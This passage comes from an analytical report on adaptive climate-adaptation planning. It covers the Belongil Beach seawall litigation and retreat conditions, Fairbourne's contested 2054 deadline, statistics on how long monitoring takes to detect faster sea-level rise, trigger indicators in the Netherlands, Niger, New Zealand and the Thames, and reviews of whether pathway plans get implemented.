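But the beach is public. Most of the walls that owners wanted to keep stood largely on public land, and a wall that saves a house can deprive the public of the sand in front of it. *Belongil court case will cost community dearly* (2016), an opinion piece in The Echo, put the beach's value to local businesses at A$20 million a year in tourism and said the walls had already destroyed half the beach in front of them. The piece was plainly one-sided, but the state's engineer had also warned in 2009 that more rock would reduce public access and increase erosion further along the spit.

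### The settlement

In 2010, 14 owners sued the council for negligence and nuisance. They wanted damages for the lost value of their properties and, in some cases, the cost of protecting them. They later sought to add claims about the retreat policy itself, arguing that even the council's continued public consideration of retreat breached its duty to them. In *Ralph Lauren 57 v Byron Shire Council* (March 2016), the Supreme Court of New South Wales allowed them to add these claims but did not decide whether the claims were valid.

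The council's insurers, who were running the defence, settled the case that August, so the court never had to decide. According to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *Ralph Lauren 57 v. Byron Shire Council*, the council may not remove the existing walls at the owners' properties unless the owners agree. The owners got one year to apply for permission to add to the walls. After that, they would have to wait 20 years before proposing anything further.

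The insurer also paid A$2.75 million, including costs. The Echo understood the owners' original claim to be for about A$100 million. The protection of the walls was probably worth more to the owners than the money.

The council's legal coordinator, Ralph James, said in *Long-running Byron Bay erosion cases resolved* that the settlement admitted no liability and had "no impact" on the planned-retreat controls. The conditions are indeed still attached to the building consents, but the council gave up control over whether the sea could reach the trigger. The walls stop the indicator, the escarpment, from moving. The owners' association had reported that properties behind rock suffered no damage in recent severe storms, so the escarpment there may stay in place as long as the rock does.

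The owners' victory was incomplete too. Three of them asked for consent to repair their failing walls, and in late 2018 the Land and Environment Court refused. Its chief judge, Brian Preston, found that the works would unreasonably limit public access to the beach. The original walls had gone up without consent, so he refused to treat them as the starting point for judging the repairs. He also thought that approving these walls would make it difficult to refuse others, and that a continuous wall would eventually run along the public beach.

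The council can't remove the walls without the owners' agreement, and the owners have been refused permission to repair them. Nobody planned this arrangement, and its outcome depends largely on how long the old rock lasts.

Preston also considered whether he could have approved the walls for only five or 30 years. His preliminary view, as Pain summarises it, was that a time limit would defeat the purpose, because the houses would need protection just as much when it expired. Retreat conditions on houses have the same problem. The owner agrees to leave while leaving is far off, but has every reason to want to stay once the trigger is reached.

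### Three attempts at a plan

The condition on each consent was meant to be part of a wider coastal plan, which needs a state minister's approval. The council adopted a draft in 2010 that would have removed public services within 20 m of the escarpment as well as houses, but withdrew it in 2011. The owners said their lawsuits forced the withdrawal, while Pain attributes it to a change in state law.

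A rule meant to last for decades has to stay in force through many elections. By 2016 a different majority on the council was considering a seawall for Belongil, so for a while councillors and their planning staff were working toward opposite goals.

The next plan left out Belongil, by agreement with state officials. In Byron Shire Council's *Mayor requests meeting with Premier on coastal zone management* (2018), the mayor, Simon Richardson, complained that the state had overridden this agreement after lobbying by landholders. Lovejoy's *Zombie coastal plan is back* (2021) reports that the council withdrew that plan too.

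Byron Shire Council's *Notice of Meeting* (2025) shows that the current attempt has reached its third stage, in which staff compare the possible measures. The council must still adopt a programme and get the minister to certify it before it can receive state money to carry the programme out. All three shortlisted options for the town centre keep some form of protective structure. That may be the right choice there, but it won't make the Belongil owners feel more fairly treated.

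In *Research reveals paralysis of leadership in NSW coastal zone management* (2013), Goodwin blamed the long delay partly on the debate about climate change, saying its focus on the distant future had let politicians on both sides put off present problems. He wasn't a neutral observer, because he had given evidence for the Vaughans, but Belongil's erosion was certainly a problem by then.

### A boundary that moves by itself

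In Texas, the public's right to use the beach moved inland with the shoreline, without a council having to order anyone out, so a house could end up on ground that the public was entitled to use. This happened on Galveston Island after Hurricane Rita in 2005, and an owner fought the state over her property rights. In 2012 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the public's right could still follow gradual erosion but could not move onto private land after a sudden storm. That distinction would exempt much of the erosion that matters at a place like Belongil, where one storm took 5 m of dune.

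### Fairbourne and the year 2054

The shoreline plan covering Fairbourne, in west Wales, had no measured trigger for retreat. Gwynedd Council and other authorities adopted the plan in 2013. It proposed to keep the village's defences for the time being and later move to "managed realignment", which means letting the shoreline move inland. Gwynedd Council's *West of Wales Shoreline Management Plan Frequently Asked Questions* says that the plan is not statutory and that there is no room to rebuild the village further back. People would therefore have to leave if realignment went ahead.

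Plans schedule the switch from holding the line to realignment by periods of years. In a grant application signed in February 2020, Gwynedd Council (2022) told the Welsh government that 20 stretches of its coast would make this switch in about 2025. The application included no sea level or erosion rate that would bring the change forward or delay it.

Fairbourne became associated with the year 2054 and the word "decommissioning". A presentation published by APSE, a British local-government association, described a masterplan to decommission the village over a long period. Buser (2019), an academic study of the village, attributes eventual decommissioning to the shoreline plan itself. But the plan doesn't use the word, according to Cambrian News' *Authorities dismiss alternative plan for Fairbourne endorsed by leading scientists*.

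Residents objected to the decision and to the way officials had handled it. In Cambrian News' *Will Fairbourne be returned to the sea by 2054*, one resident said that officials had repeatedly used the date and now denied that it had ever been fixed. She also said nobody had explained where the villagers would go or who would house them. The local community council asked for a reversal, citing an alternative defence plan by the geologist Graham Hall, whose findings the authorities rejected. Gwynedd Council replied in Cambrian News' *Fairbourne* that it had no formal plan to decommission the village and that Natural Resources Wales was responsible for the defences.

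According to the same resident, officials now say they will follow the science as it develops. This is reasonable, and closer to adaptive planning than a date picked decades ahead. But without a stated indicator and level, residents can't tell what would end the defence of their homes or whether it is getting closer. New Zealand's Hawke's Bay has so far avoided this argument by putting retreat at least 50 years away.

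A more recent report, Cambrian News' *Fairbourne beach to be reprofiled to protect village from the waves*, describes contractors reshaping the beach. It also cites correspondence suggesting that officials are ready to drop both the village's decommissioning and the 2054 deadline.

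## How soon can a monitored indicator give reliable warning?

A single tide gauge may need 20 to 40 years to show reliably that the sea has started rising about 2 mm a year faster. Some flood defences take no longer than that to plan and build. Planners can get earlier warning by choosing better indicators or projecting an indicator forward, but that warning is usually less certain or less persuasive to decision-makers.

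### Why natural variability hides a trend

Winds, air pressure and ocean currents can raise or lower the average sea level at a gauge by several centimetres from one year to the next. The long-term trend is only a few millimetres a year, so in a five-year record, a couple of high years at the end look the same as a faster rise. Over 50 years, the ups and downs largely cancel out while the trend keeps adding up.

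Suppose a planner fits a straight line to n yearly values, and each value differs from the line by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. The standard error of the fitted trend, which is the typical size of the error in it, is about

σ√(12/n³).

Doubling the length of the record divides the error by about 2.8, because a longer record has more points and spreads them over more time.

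The two rates measured at Southend make a convenient example. Suppose the planner knows that the sea used to rise by 1.4 mm a year and wants to show that it now rises by 3.6 mm. The difference is 2.2 mm a year. With yearly noise of 30 mm, the planner needs a record long enough for two standard errors to equal 2.2 mm:

n³ = 12 × (2 × 30 ÷ 2.2)² ≈ 8,900, so n ≈ 21 years.

Twenty-one years is an optimistic estimate. Even if the sea were rising at exactly 3.6 mm a year, the fitted trend would have only an even chance of passing the test by then, because the estimate is as likely to come out low as high. High years also tend to follow high years, whereas the calculation treats each year's noise as independent. If the correlation between one year's noise and the next is r, the standard error grows by a factor of about √((1+r)/(1−r)).

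The planner may not know the old rate precisely either, which is a minor problem with a century of earlier data but a large one if the gauge is new.

| Assumptions | Years of data after the change |
|---|---|
| Independent noise, old rate known, even chance of detection | 21 |
| The same, but with about five chances in six of detection | 27 |
| Even chance, old rate estimated from an equally long earlier record | 26 |
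| Even chance, correlation of 0.5 from year to year | 30 |
| Even chance, with both the correlation and the estimated old rate | 38 |

All these cases assume a sudden change from one steady rate to another. A gradual acceleration is harder to detect. If the rate of rise increases by 0.1 mm a year each year, and the noise is again 30 mm and independent, the estimated acceleration takes about 48 years to reach two standard errors. By then the sea is rising almost 5 mm a year faster than at the start.

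### Detection compared with lead time

If the works take 10 to 20 years, a planner who waits 21 years for the evidence will finish them 31 to 41 years after the change. Whether that is too late depends on how much safety margin the present defence has left.

The invented town has 0.40 m to spare and needs 20 years to replace its wall. If sea-level rise speeds up from 6 mm to 10 mm a year, the difference is larger than at Southend, and the town has an even chance of detecting it after about 14 years, during which the sea rises 0.14 m. At the faster rate, the town has to decide to replace the wall by the time the sea has risen 0.20 m. It therefore has at least an even chance of detecting the speed-up in time only if the speed-up begins before the sea has risen 0.06 m, or within about the first ten years.

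If the faster rise begins later, when the sea has already risen 0.15 m, the town detects it at 0.29 m. By then the town has already started work, because it calculated a trigger of 0.28 m for the slower rate. Monitoring the rate therefore doesn't help, and the town still finishes eight years late.

This is why monitoring works best for measures with short lead times. A council that can add sand to a beach within months can wait for good evidence, but a new barrier takes so long to build that councils often have to commit to it before that evidence is available.

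### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm occurs when an indicator reaches its set level but the underlying change has not happened. A missed alarm occurs when the change has happened but the indicator stays below that level. With a fixed amount of data, planners can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

If the town uses the trend over the past ten years as its indicator, independent noise of 30 mm gives that trend a standard error of about 3.3 mm a year. This is nearly as large as the difference between 6 and 10 mm a year that the town wants to detect.

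| Ten-year trend that counts as an alarm | Chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 6 mm | Chance of a missed alarm if the true rate is 10 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mm a year | 27% | 27% |
| 10 mm a year | 11% | 50% |
| 12 mm a year | 3% | 73% |

These chances apply to a single ten-year period. If the town uses 10 mm and repeats the test in three successive decades, it has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm even though nothing has changed.

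A longer record reduces both errors. With 20 years of data and a level of 8 mm, each falls to about 4%. But the town has to wait ten more years for those data, and the sea may rise another 0.10 m in that time.

The right balance depends on the consequences of each mistake. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, suggest grading signals by their statistical significance. A signal is strong if natural variability would produce it less than 5% of the time, moderate at 5–15%, and weak up to about 25%. A weak signal can justify research or preparation, while an expensive flood defence normally needs a strong one. But a weak signal may have to be enough for works that take 20 to 30 years, especially if projections confirm it.

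This is sensible because a council can protect land for a barrier on much weaker evidence than it needs to build one. The Dutch had not applied the grades when the paper appeared. The Delta Programme counted any observed trend or change in frequency as a signal, without specifying a significance level or a threshold value for the indicator.

### Five criteria for an indicator

Haasnoot and colleagues propose five criteria for choosing indicators and the levels attached to them. The examples in the table come from the plans in London, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

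| Criterion | What it requires | An example that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Measurability | Someone can observe the indicator and its critical level | Residents' attitudes along the Thames, which still had no baseline in 2021 |
| Timeliness | The warning leaves enough time to prepare and carry out the next measure | A decline in protected species on the IJsselmeer |
| Reliability | False and missed alarms are unlikely | Two bad road closures in five years in Hawke's Bay |
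| Convincibility | Decision-makers find the evidence believable | The first warning about Antarctica, which the Dutch ministry doubted |
| Institutional connectivity | The indicator fits the way the responsible organisations make decisions | The eight Dutch indicators, which had no direct link to the Signal Group's advice |

The criteria conflict. Flood damage, for example, does well on convincibility but badly on timeliness and reliability. Planners who monitor a mixture of indicators to get around this have to account for any that are correlated, since two measures of the same thing aren't independent evidence.

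Some people consulted in the Delta Programme questioned whether the monitoring system would add much, because the programme already used scenarios and updated its plans every six years. Their challenge was fair, because much of the later change in the Dutch plans came through those updates.

### When Dutch indicators should give a signal

For the Delta Programme, researchers simulated many possible versions of future weather and checked when a trend would stand out. They assumed a warm, dry scenario with 4°C of warming by 2100. According to Haasnoot and colleagues, the signals should appear at about these dates:

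- sea level: between 2018 and 2035
- the yearly maximum precipitation deficit, a measure of drought: between 2025 and 2035
- average river flow in the summer half of the year: between 2035 and 2045

For the precipitation deficit, this means that half of the simulated futures show a significant trend by then, so the Netherlands could easily see no significant trend by that date even in a rapidly changing climate. How useful the dates are also depends on the measure. A signal in 2035 would be early enough to enlarge a water inlet by 2050, but would leave little time to replace a storm-surge barrier by then.

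The sea-level forecast seems to have been about right, since the rise along the Dutch coast has visibly accelerated. Dutch measurements go back to 1890, which makes the acceleration much easier to detect because the earlier rate is well known. A country that installed its first gauge in 2000 could experience the same acceleration and be unable to show it.

An earlier study, *Transient scenarios for robust climate change adaptation illustrated for water management* (Haasnoot, Schellekens and colleagues, 2015), simulated the Rhine's daily flow from 2001 to 2100. It ran 20 simulations with no climate change, 20 with moderate change and 20 with a warmer, drier climate. Within each group, the simulations differed only through natural variability. An indicator gave a signal when its value went outside the range of the 20 simulations without climate change. The table shows the results for the warmer,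 drier climate.

| Indicator for the Rhine | First signal in any version | Signal in half the versions | Signal in all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average flow, July to October | 2003 | 2024 | 2036 |
| Days with flow below 1,200 m³ a second | 2003 | 2029 | 2050 |
| Low flow expected once in 10 years | 2020 | 2078 | 2096 |
| Days with flow above 6,000 m³ a second | 2003 | 2043 | not by 2100 |
| Peak flow expected once in 10 years | 2016 | 2050 | not by 2100 |
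| Average flow, December to March | 2030 | not by 2100 | not by 2100 |

Average summer flow gives a signal more than 50 years before the one-in-ten-year low flow does, although both measure the same river drying out. The average uses every day of the season, while the one-in-ten-year flow depends on a few extreme events. The low-flow signal could also appear and later vanish, which would confuse anyone who had started to act on it.

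The signals in 2003 are almost certainly false alarms, because the simulated climate had been changing for only two years. With moderate climate change, none of the low-flow indicators gave a signal by 2100 in even half of the versions. The absence of a signal is therefore weak evidence that the climate is stable, though it isn't necessarily a failure, since a smaller change may need less of a response.

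The earlier study dates the signal in summer flow to 2024, and the later one to 2035–2045. They define a signal differently, which probably explains much of the gap, so the choice of test can move the warning by a decade or two. The earlier date has been closer to what happened in real rivers, judging by the decline in low flows that the Signal Group reported in 2024.

The researchers concluded that high flows, by contrast, gave no clear and timely signal, even though the average high flow across all the simulations rose. River monitoring would therefore give the Dutch warning of drought long before it gave warning of floods.

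Yet people reacted to floods. The researchers showed students and water professionals one simulated century of Rhine flow, in steps of 25 years, and asked whether they would act. Almost nobody chose to act in 2025 or 2050. After two large peak flows appeared in the next step, everyone wanted to act immediately. The last 25 years had no more peaks, and some participants decided that they had spent the money too late or on the wrong thing.

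The researchers saw similar behaviour in more than 50 sessions of a water-management game. Players often took a flood as proof of climate change, but they couldn't tell whether their simulated river's climate was changing. The game involved no real money, so it isn't strong evidence about how governments behave. But professional long-term planners made the same mistake as the other players, which suggests that explaining the statistics to them won't be enough.

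### A test on the Niger River

Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, tested two flood indicators against real records. They imagined that Niamey, the capital of Niger, had adopted an adaptive plan in 1985, when its levees could hold back a flow of 2,000 m³ a second. The city would accept a flood no more than once in 25 years on average, and would raise the levees to hold back 2,700 m³ a second if floods became more frequent.

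The first indicator was the average yearly peak flow over the past 15 years. The second was the highest peak in the past 25 years. The researchers used a statistical model of extreme flows to compare them on two main qualities. "Relevance" is how closely an indicator follows what matters, here the frequency of floods. "Observability" is how accurately and precisely the indicator can be estimated from the data.

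The average was fairly precise, but it hardly responded if the peaks became more variable without becoming higher on average, a change that would also cause more floods. The 25-year maximum responded to increases in both the height and the variability of the peaks, but was much noisier. The researchers also checked whether a set of indicators covered every important uncertainty without needless duplication. By that standard, the maximum was adequate on its own, but the average was not.

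Raso and colleagues then applied the indicators to the flows measured from 1985 to 2013. The average started to rise in 1997 and passed the highest of its possible trigger values in 2012. The maximum stayed below its lowest trigger value until 2010, then rose and passed its trigger with reasonable confidence in 2012. They treat the average as the early warning and the maximum as confirmation. They consider both indicators successful, but acknowledge that the indicators gave no clear-cut signal that the city had to adapt.

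"Successful" seems generous if the aim is to act in time. The trigger was set at what this report calls the adaptation threshold, the point at which floods have already become too frequent, and it allowed no time for raising the levees. The maximum, which is the highest peak in 25 years, warns even later. The levees were just high enough for a one-in-25-year flood, so the maximum reaches its trigger at about the flow that overtops them.

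The city could have started planning in response to the rise in the average after 1997, and might then have had the higher levees by 2012. But nobody in 1997 could have known that the rise would continue. The test covers one river and one period of rapid change, and a slower change might well have taken longer to confirm.

### Counting small floods

One remedy is to count small floods, which happen often enough to provide data, instead of waiting for large ones. In New Zealand, *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* does this for the signal, trigger and threshold described at the start of this report. Each is defined as five storm tides above a given height in ten years. The heights differ, so the smaller events should become frequent first.

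This method combines the effects of tides, storms and changes in average sea level in one count. That is an advantage in New Zealand, where El Niño and a slower Pacific cycle make average sea level vary a lot over ten years. But the method assumes that storms will behave as they have in the past.

The median dates for reaching the signal, trigger and threshold are 2030, 2043 and 2054, but the three levels may not be reached in that order. The researchers have high confidence (80%) that the signal will come before the threshold, but only medium confidence (50%) that the trigger will. A lower trigger height would be safer, but it might be reached decades too soon. The researchers found it difficult to avoid both a trigger that comes too late and one that comes too soon using physical measurements alone, and they recommend adding social and economic indicators.

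Counting also takes time. The dates mark the start of each ten-year period, but the fifth event may not come until near its end. A council that waited for the full count might confirm the trigger in about 2052, two years before the median start of the period in which large floods become that frequent.

The New Zealand signal and threshold don't work everywhere. At Cabo San Lucas in Mexico and in Zanzibar, where tides dominate, the rarest high waters are only slightly higher than common ones, so a small rise in sea level makes the rare ones frequent. The signal is already occurring there. At Galveston in Texas and Cuxhaven in Germany, storm surges make rare floods much higher than common ones, and the threshold is unlikely to occur before 2200.

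For Galveston and Cuxhaven, the researchers suggest counting three events in ten years instead of five. This gives an earlier warning but also more false alarms. The signal there uses a height that has an 18% chance of being reached in any year. If the years are independent and the sea doesn't rise, there is still about a one-in-four chance that the sea will reach that height in three or more years of a given decade. For the New Zealand signal, which requires five, the chance is about 2%.

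### Watching the causes

Planners can also monitor an indicator closer to the cause, such as global mean sea level. It varies less from year to year than the level at one gauge, because local ups and downs partly cancel across the oceans. In the Southend example, reducing the noise from 30 mm to 10 mm would cut the wait from 21 years to 10. Haasnoot and colleagues recommended that the Dutch monitor global mean sea level for this reason, along with combined flow records from ten rivers. They also suggested counting alarms for possible barrier closures as well as actual closures, because alarms are more frequent.

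Ice-sheet loss is even closer to the cause of the most dangerous scenarios. If Antarctica began to lose ice much faster, measurements of the ice could show it before the extra sea-level rise was detectable at Rotterdam. This is presumably why the Signal Group asked for permanent monitoring of signs that a tipping point is near.

But a city can't work out how high to build from a measurement of ice alone. Planners also have to estimate how long the loss will continue and how much of the water will reach their coast, which brings back the uncertainty that monitoring was supposed to reduce. Haasnoot and colleagues also note that abrupt changes are less likely to give a signal in advance. A city with a 30-year lead time could therefore monitor the right cause closely and still have too little warning.

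### Projecting the indicator forward

The number of Thames Barrier closures has been too erratic to show when the average will reach the Environment Agency's limit of 50 a year, so planners can benefit from projecting future closures instead of waiting for them to happen.

Haigh, D’Arcy and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Acceleration in the Number of Closures of Storm Surge Barriers*, describe the tool that the Agency used when it brought the upstream deadline forward to 2050. It works in four steps:

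1. It predicts the height of every high tide to 2150, including cycles that last 4.4 and 18.6 years.
2. It creates 500 artificial records of storm surges and sea level with the same seasonal pattern and variability as past measurements, and adds a projection of sea-level rise.
3. It adds river flows by choosing whole years at random from the record since 1883.
4. It applies the barrier's closure rules to each high tide and counts the closures.

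The researchers ran the tool on the barrier's first 42 years. It produced an average of 217 closures, compared with the actual 221. Individual simulations ranged from 146 to 309, so London could have had a third fewer closures or 40% more over those four decades through natural variability alone.

The close match shows that the tool can reproduce the total with a plausible setting, but it isn't an independent test of the tool's forecasts, because the researchers chose that setting to fit the record. The Agency closes the barrier on a forecast, so the tool lowers the closure level to allow for forecast error, and an allowance of 0.19 m fitted the record best. The number of closures depends heavily on this allowance. For the 1990s, the tool gives one closure a year with no allowance, two with 0.1 m, four with 0.2 m and eight with 0.3 m.

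The next table gives the average number of closures a year if nobody raises the upstream walls. The first three columns use the upper part of the likely range of sea-level rise for each level of emissions. The last column uses an unlikely but dangerous case.

| Decade | Low emissions | Medium emissions | High emissions | Extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020s | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2030s | 23 | 23 | 25 | 31 |
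| 2040s | 24 | 26 | 31 | 49 |
| 2050s | 45 | 55 | 66 | 118 |
| 2060s | 50 | 66 | 86 | 190 |

With low or medium emissions, closures barely increase between the 2030s and 2040s, then roughly double, mainly because of the 18.6-year tidal cycle. Someone watching only the number of closures could reasonably conclude in 2049 that the problem had levelled off, just before the barrier reached its limit. The tool prevents this mistake because astronomers can predict the tides very accurately.

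These results also help interpret the reported warning that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. Haigh and colleagues expect individual years to start reaching 50 closures in the 2030s, near the peak of the tidal cycle, but even in the extreme case they expect that decade to average 31 a year. The warning therefore probably refers to a bad year, unless the Agency has newer and more pessimistic forecasts.

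The tool projects that, under high emissions, raising the walls by 0.5 m by 2050 as planned and ending some closures for river floods would bring closures back to roughly today's level. Closures would approach 50 a year again just before 2090, when the second raising is due. Planners could not get this projection by counting past closures, because it depends on walls that don't exist yet.

The tool also shows that better forecasting would greatly reduce the number of closures. With high emissions, there would be an average of 49 closures a year in the 2040s if the allowance for forecast error is 0.3 m, and 19 if it is 0.1 m. This difference is larger than the one between low emissions and the extreme case in the same decade. Brand and Haigh explain that the Agency can use the tool to check what happens if its forecasts don't improve as planned. Dutch and American organisations are also using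 versions of the tool.

The projection tool treats the random part of each month's average sea level as independent of the month before. If high months tend to follow high months, as high years tend to follow high years, runs of bad years will be more common than in its simulations. The researchers also call their treatment of river flow simple and are working on a better one.

The choice of sea-level projection is a larger source of uncertainty. The average passes 50 in the 2040s in the extreme case, the 2050s with medium or high emissions, and the 2060s with low emissions. These dates are up to two decades apart, and the Agency has to plan the walls before the gauge at Southend can show which projection is right.

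## Do reviews of many plans find the same, and is it too early to judge?

Like the individual cases, reviews of many plans and studies show that planners have drawn up many pathways, but they offer little evidence that authorities have carried them out. The largest reviews don't count how many authorities kept up their monitoring, switched to another measure or built anything. It is too early to judge the biggest works, most of which were not due by 2026, but monitoring and preparation were due from the start. The reviews can't show whether flexible plans cause more delay than fixed ones, because they don't compare similar places with and without flexible plans.

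### What the reviews counted

The largest review is *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, by Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024). They collected every paper in a large database that cited at least one of three founding works on pathways, then narrowed the set by keyword search and hand screening. They added 26 papers from other sources and analysed 238 in depth.

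| What the researchers looked for | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cites a founding work | 1,442 |
| Uses "pathway" and "adapt" in its title, abstract or keywords | 355 |
| Analysed in depth | 238 |
| Contains a case study | 167 |
| Case study involves local people, officials or other stakeholders | 68 |
| Identifies indicators to monitor | 18 |
| Sets trigger values | 13 |
| Shows that an authority kept up its monitoring | no count |
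| Shows that an authority switched measures | no count |
| Shows that an authority built the next measure | no count |

Only about 8% of the papers analysed in depth identified indicators. Most of the trigger values were included so that a computer model could generate pathways. Haasnoot and colleagues also caution that a case study with stakeholders didn't necessarily lead to a plan.

They found "limited evidence of plan implementation" and gave several reasons. Most planning instruments are static, and decision-makers don't like to leave developers uncertain about the rules. Developers also want quick returns, and the politicians who grant permission have short terms of office.

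A smaller review, *Decisions, options, and actions in the face of uncertainty* (Cradock-Henry, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), covered papers published from January 2012 to May 2021. The researchers screened 257 papers and kept 49 that they judged to have applied the method and explained it well enough for others to repeat. But they could not classify the methods of eight of these, which were conceptual or used hypothetical cases. Seven of the 49 concerned the Thames or the Rhine delta, so there were fewer separate plans than papers.

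Only three of the 49 papers discussed problems with monitoring, probably because few projects had got far enough to have them. Cradock-Henry and colleagues left out reports that had not been peer reviewed, and a council would normally use such reports to record what it had measured or built. They conclude that pathways have "a proven track record", especially for floods and coastal hazards, but they show only a record of making plans.

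Malekpour and Newig (2020), in *Putting adaptive planning into practice*, came closer to studying what authorities do. They compared 40 real-world cases with an ideal adaptive process and found practice "far from ideal". Their statistical tests suggest that adaptive planning needs an organisation to coordinate it and investment that extends beyond short budget cycles. The finding on investment fits the funding problems in Hawke's Bay and the Netherlands. But an authority could follow the ideal process closely and still fail to build a wall on time.

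According to a review of 37 infrastructure case studies, *Decision making under deep uncertainties* (Bonjean Stanton and Roelich, 2021), methods of this kind are effective at producing plans but largely leave out the organisations and individuals who have to make the decisions. This may be one reason for the gap between plans and action.

Magnan, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Status of global coastal adaptation*, used expert judgement instead of counting papers. Seventeen experts scored 61 coastal places, chosen to cover a range of cities and rural areas, on topics such as knowledge of risk, action taken and long-term pathways. The median total score was 39 out of 76. Pathways were among the weakest areas. About 54% of the urban places and 68% of the rural ones scored low or worse on weighing up options and sequencing them.

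London scored 68 and Rotterdam more than 60, but these scores aren't independent evidence that pathways work, because places earn points for having them. Places can also earn points for intentions. Hawke's Bay and Byron Bay got very high scores for defining their adaptation goals, although Hawke's Bay had not funded its strategy and Byron Bay had not enforced its retreat conditions.

Surveys of practitioners add little evidence. When the University of Exeter (2026) polled 24 members of a group of adaptation practitioners, four had helped to create a pathway and one more knew that their organisation had one. Twelve were unfamiliar with the idea. The sample is too small to generalise from, but these people had an interest in adaptation, so officials in general are unlikely to know the idea better. In ClimateXChange's *International review of setting and monitoring climate change adaptation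 targets* (2026), a panel of experts said that funding for planning, delivery and monitoring was insufficient and unstable. They were discussing adaptation targets in general, so the problem isn't limited to pathways.

### Reviewers who helped design the method

Four people wrote the 2024 review. Two of them, Marjolijn Haasnoot and Jan Kwakkel, helped to create DAPP in 2013, and a third, Judy Lawrence, was a lead author of New Zealand's guidance. Haasnoot also helped to assess the 61 coastal places, as did Rob Bell, another lead author of that guidance. Nicholas Cradock-Henry had written about his own pathways projects before joining Lawrence and Bell in reviewing New Zealand's decade of practice. He and his colleagues describe a field that grew from "a small, closely connected cohort".

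Insiders have the advantage of knowing about cases that never reach a journal, but Haasnoot and colleagues relied mostly on their own experience and on planning documents to judge whether pathways had improved decisions. They list New York among the places that monitor for signals in practice. One of the two works they cite for this is the 2019 chapter that asked the city to set up its indicator system, which the city apparently never did.

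In *10 years of adaptive pathways planning*, a summary of the review for a wider audience, Haasnoot writes that the method "helps to accelerate adaptation", but the review did not measure how quickly authorities adapted, with or without pathways.

Outsiders can make similar mistakes if they rely on promises in the plans. In *Adaptive Planning Approaches for Coastal Climate Adaptation*, Valente and Pinho (2025) of the University of Porto compared the Thames and Dutch plans. They found few implemented plans besides those two and New York's. They treat the Dutch monitoring system as operating since 2017, but also report that its design was too optimistic and some parts took several years to prepare.

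### Were any triggers due by 2026?

One defence of these plans is that they were meant to last a century, and the reviews looked at little more than the first decade. Suppose the invented town had adopted its plan in 2012. If it correctly expected the sea to rise 6 mm a year, it would reach its trigger in 2059. If it correctly expected 10 mm a year, it would reach its trigger in 2032. In both cases, the council would have been right not to build anything by 2026.

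This is a good defence for the large works. London doesn't have to finish raising its downstream walls until 2040, and several pathways in Hawke's Bay begin with 20 years of the status quo. Valente and Pinho argue that postponing large, irreversible structures has kept options open in both London and the Netherlands. A review may therefore find few new barriers because they aren't due yet.

But a plan needs a trigger level before anyone can say that the sea hasn't reached it, and most of the other steps don't depend on the sea.

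| What has not happened | Does "too early" explain it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of a work due decades from now | Yes | A replacement for the Thames Barrier |
| Setting a trigger level | No | The Dutch pathway maps |
| Regular measurement | No | New York's indicator system |
| Funding a step that is already due | No | First works at Haumoana in Hawke's Bay |
| A decision after a level was probably reached | No | Retreat from Belongil Beach in Byron Shire |

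Missed monitoring is the hardest of these to excuse, because detecting a change takes decades of data and nobody can go back and take the early readings. Updating the maps costs little compared with building anything, yet the Dutch programme, which reports every year, published no new pathway maps between the 2014 originals and 2023, according to Valente and Pinho.

The argument that it is too early to judge also gets weaker if lead times turn out to be longer than planned, as has happened in London. Some decisions that look distant may therefore be needed sooner.

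London will be much easier to judge in 2040, when its first large deadlines fall due.

### Do flexible plans give cover for delay?

Critics could say that a trigger lets politicians agree to something unpopular without having to do it. Some planners expect this. Royal HaskoningDHV's *How do we get it done?*, part of the coastal plans for Thames-Coromandel in New Zealand, says that people typically ask for protection early, but that the trigger for retreat is likely to be "delayed for as long as possible".

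Another part of the same plans, *Monitor, review and adjust (MfE Steps 9 & 10)*, lets triggers change as data improve or as people become more or less willing to accept risk. A plan for the next century has to allow for this, but it also means that residents can ask the council to move an unwelcome trigger as they get close to it.

Triggers are attractive partly because they make a policy easier to accept now. Where communities hesitate over policies that seem too aggressive or burdensome to property owners, the Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions suggests agreeing actions and thresholds in advance, with a set monitoring schedule. This could get a council started when it would otherwise do nothing, but it could also lead to a repeat of what happened in Byron.

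The 2024 review contains several examples that bear on the charge:

- On the Eyre Peninsula in South Australia, decision-makers and residents became less anxious about adaptation once they understood that they didn't have to do everything soon. That may have been the right conclusion, but it would also be a comfortable one for a council that wanted to do nothing.
- In a Swedish trial, planners learned more about the uncertainty and then used it to justify static solutions. They were unwilling to prescribe future actions that might be hard to enforce.
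- US courts have rejected adaptive plans for water management because the plans didn't specify how agencies would meet their legal duties.
- Along New Zealand's Hutt River, residents asked for managed retreat soon, although the pathway allowed it to come later. Money was available at the time and might not have been in future, and they wanted to spare the people affected further uncertainty.

The Hutt River case shows that a pathway doesn't have to lead to delay. But the residents had a reason to act that was unrelated to water levels, and a plan that required them to wait for a trigger might have served them badly.

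The choice of scenarios can also make waiting look safer than it is. Valente and Pinho report that the Dutch had considered a high-end sea-level rise of 1.3 m before the Delta Programme began, but the programme dropped it after it caused public debate, and developed its strategies with scenarios of 0.35 to 0.85 m. Around Rotterdam, planners found that the existing defences could cope with every scenario without radical changes, which made it hard to identify thresholds at which they would need a different approach. They later tested the chosen strategies against more extreme scenarios. London's planners had considered rises of up to 4.2 m from the start, and had much less trouble identifying thresholds.

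Defenders of flexible plans can reply that fixed plans also run late. Planning and building the Thames Barrier took decades, long before anyone had drawn a pathway map. The Dutch were late with freshwater measures they had already agreed, so waiting for a trigger can't explain that delay.

A fixed plan can also go out of date before it is fully built. Haasnoot and colleagues write that Dutch researchers developed pathways after new climate scenarios forced changes to regulations and existing plans. The researchers wanted a method that would depend less on the current scenarios.

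The criticism that these plans delay action is most convincing for retreat, as at Byron. For walls and barriers, the evidence shows that delay is common under both kinds of plan, but not which kind has more.

### The missing comparison

To find out, researchers would need to match places with similar flood risks, wealth, existing defences and funding sources, some with a pathway plan and others with a fixed one. They could then compare how long each authority took to decide and build, how many years its defences were below standard, and how much it spent on defences that proved too high or too low.

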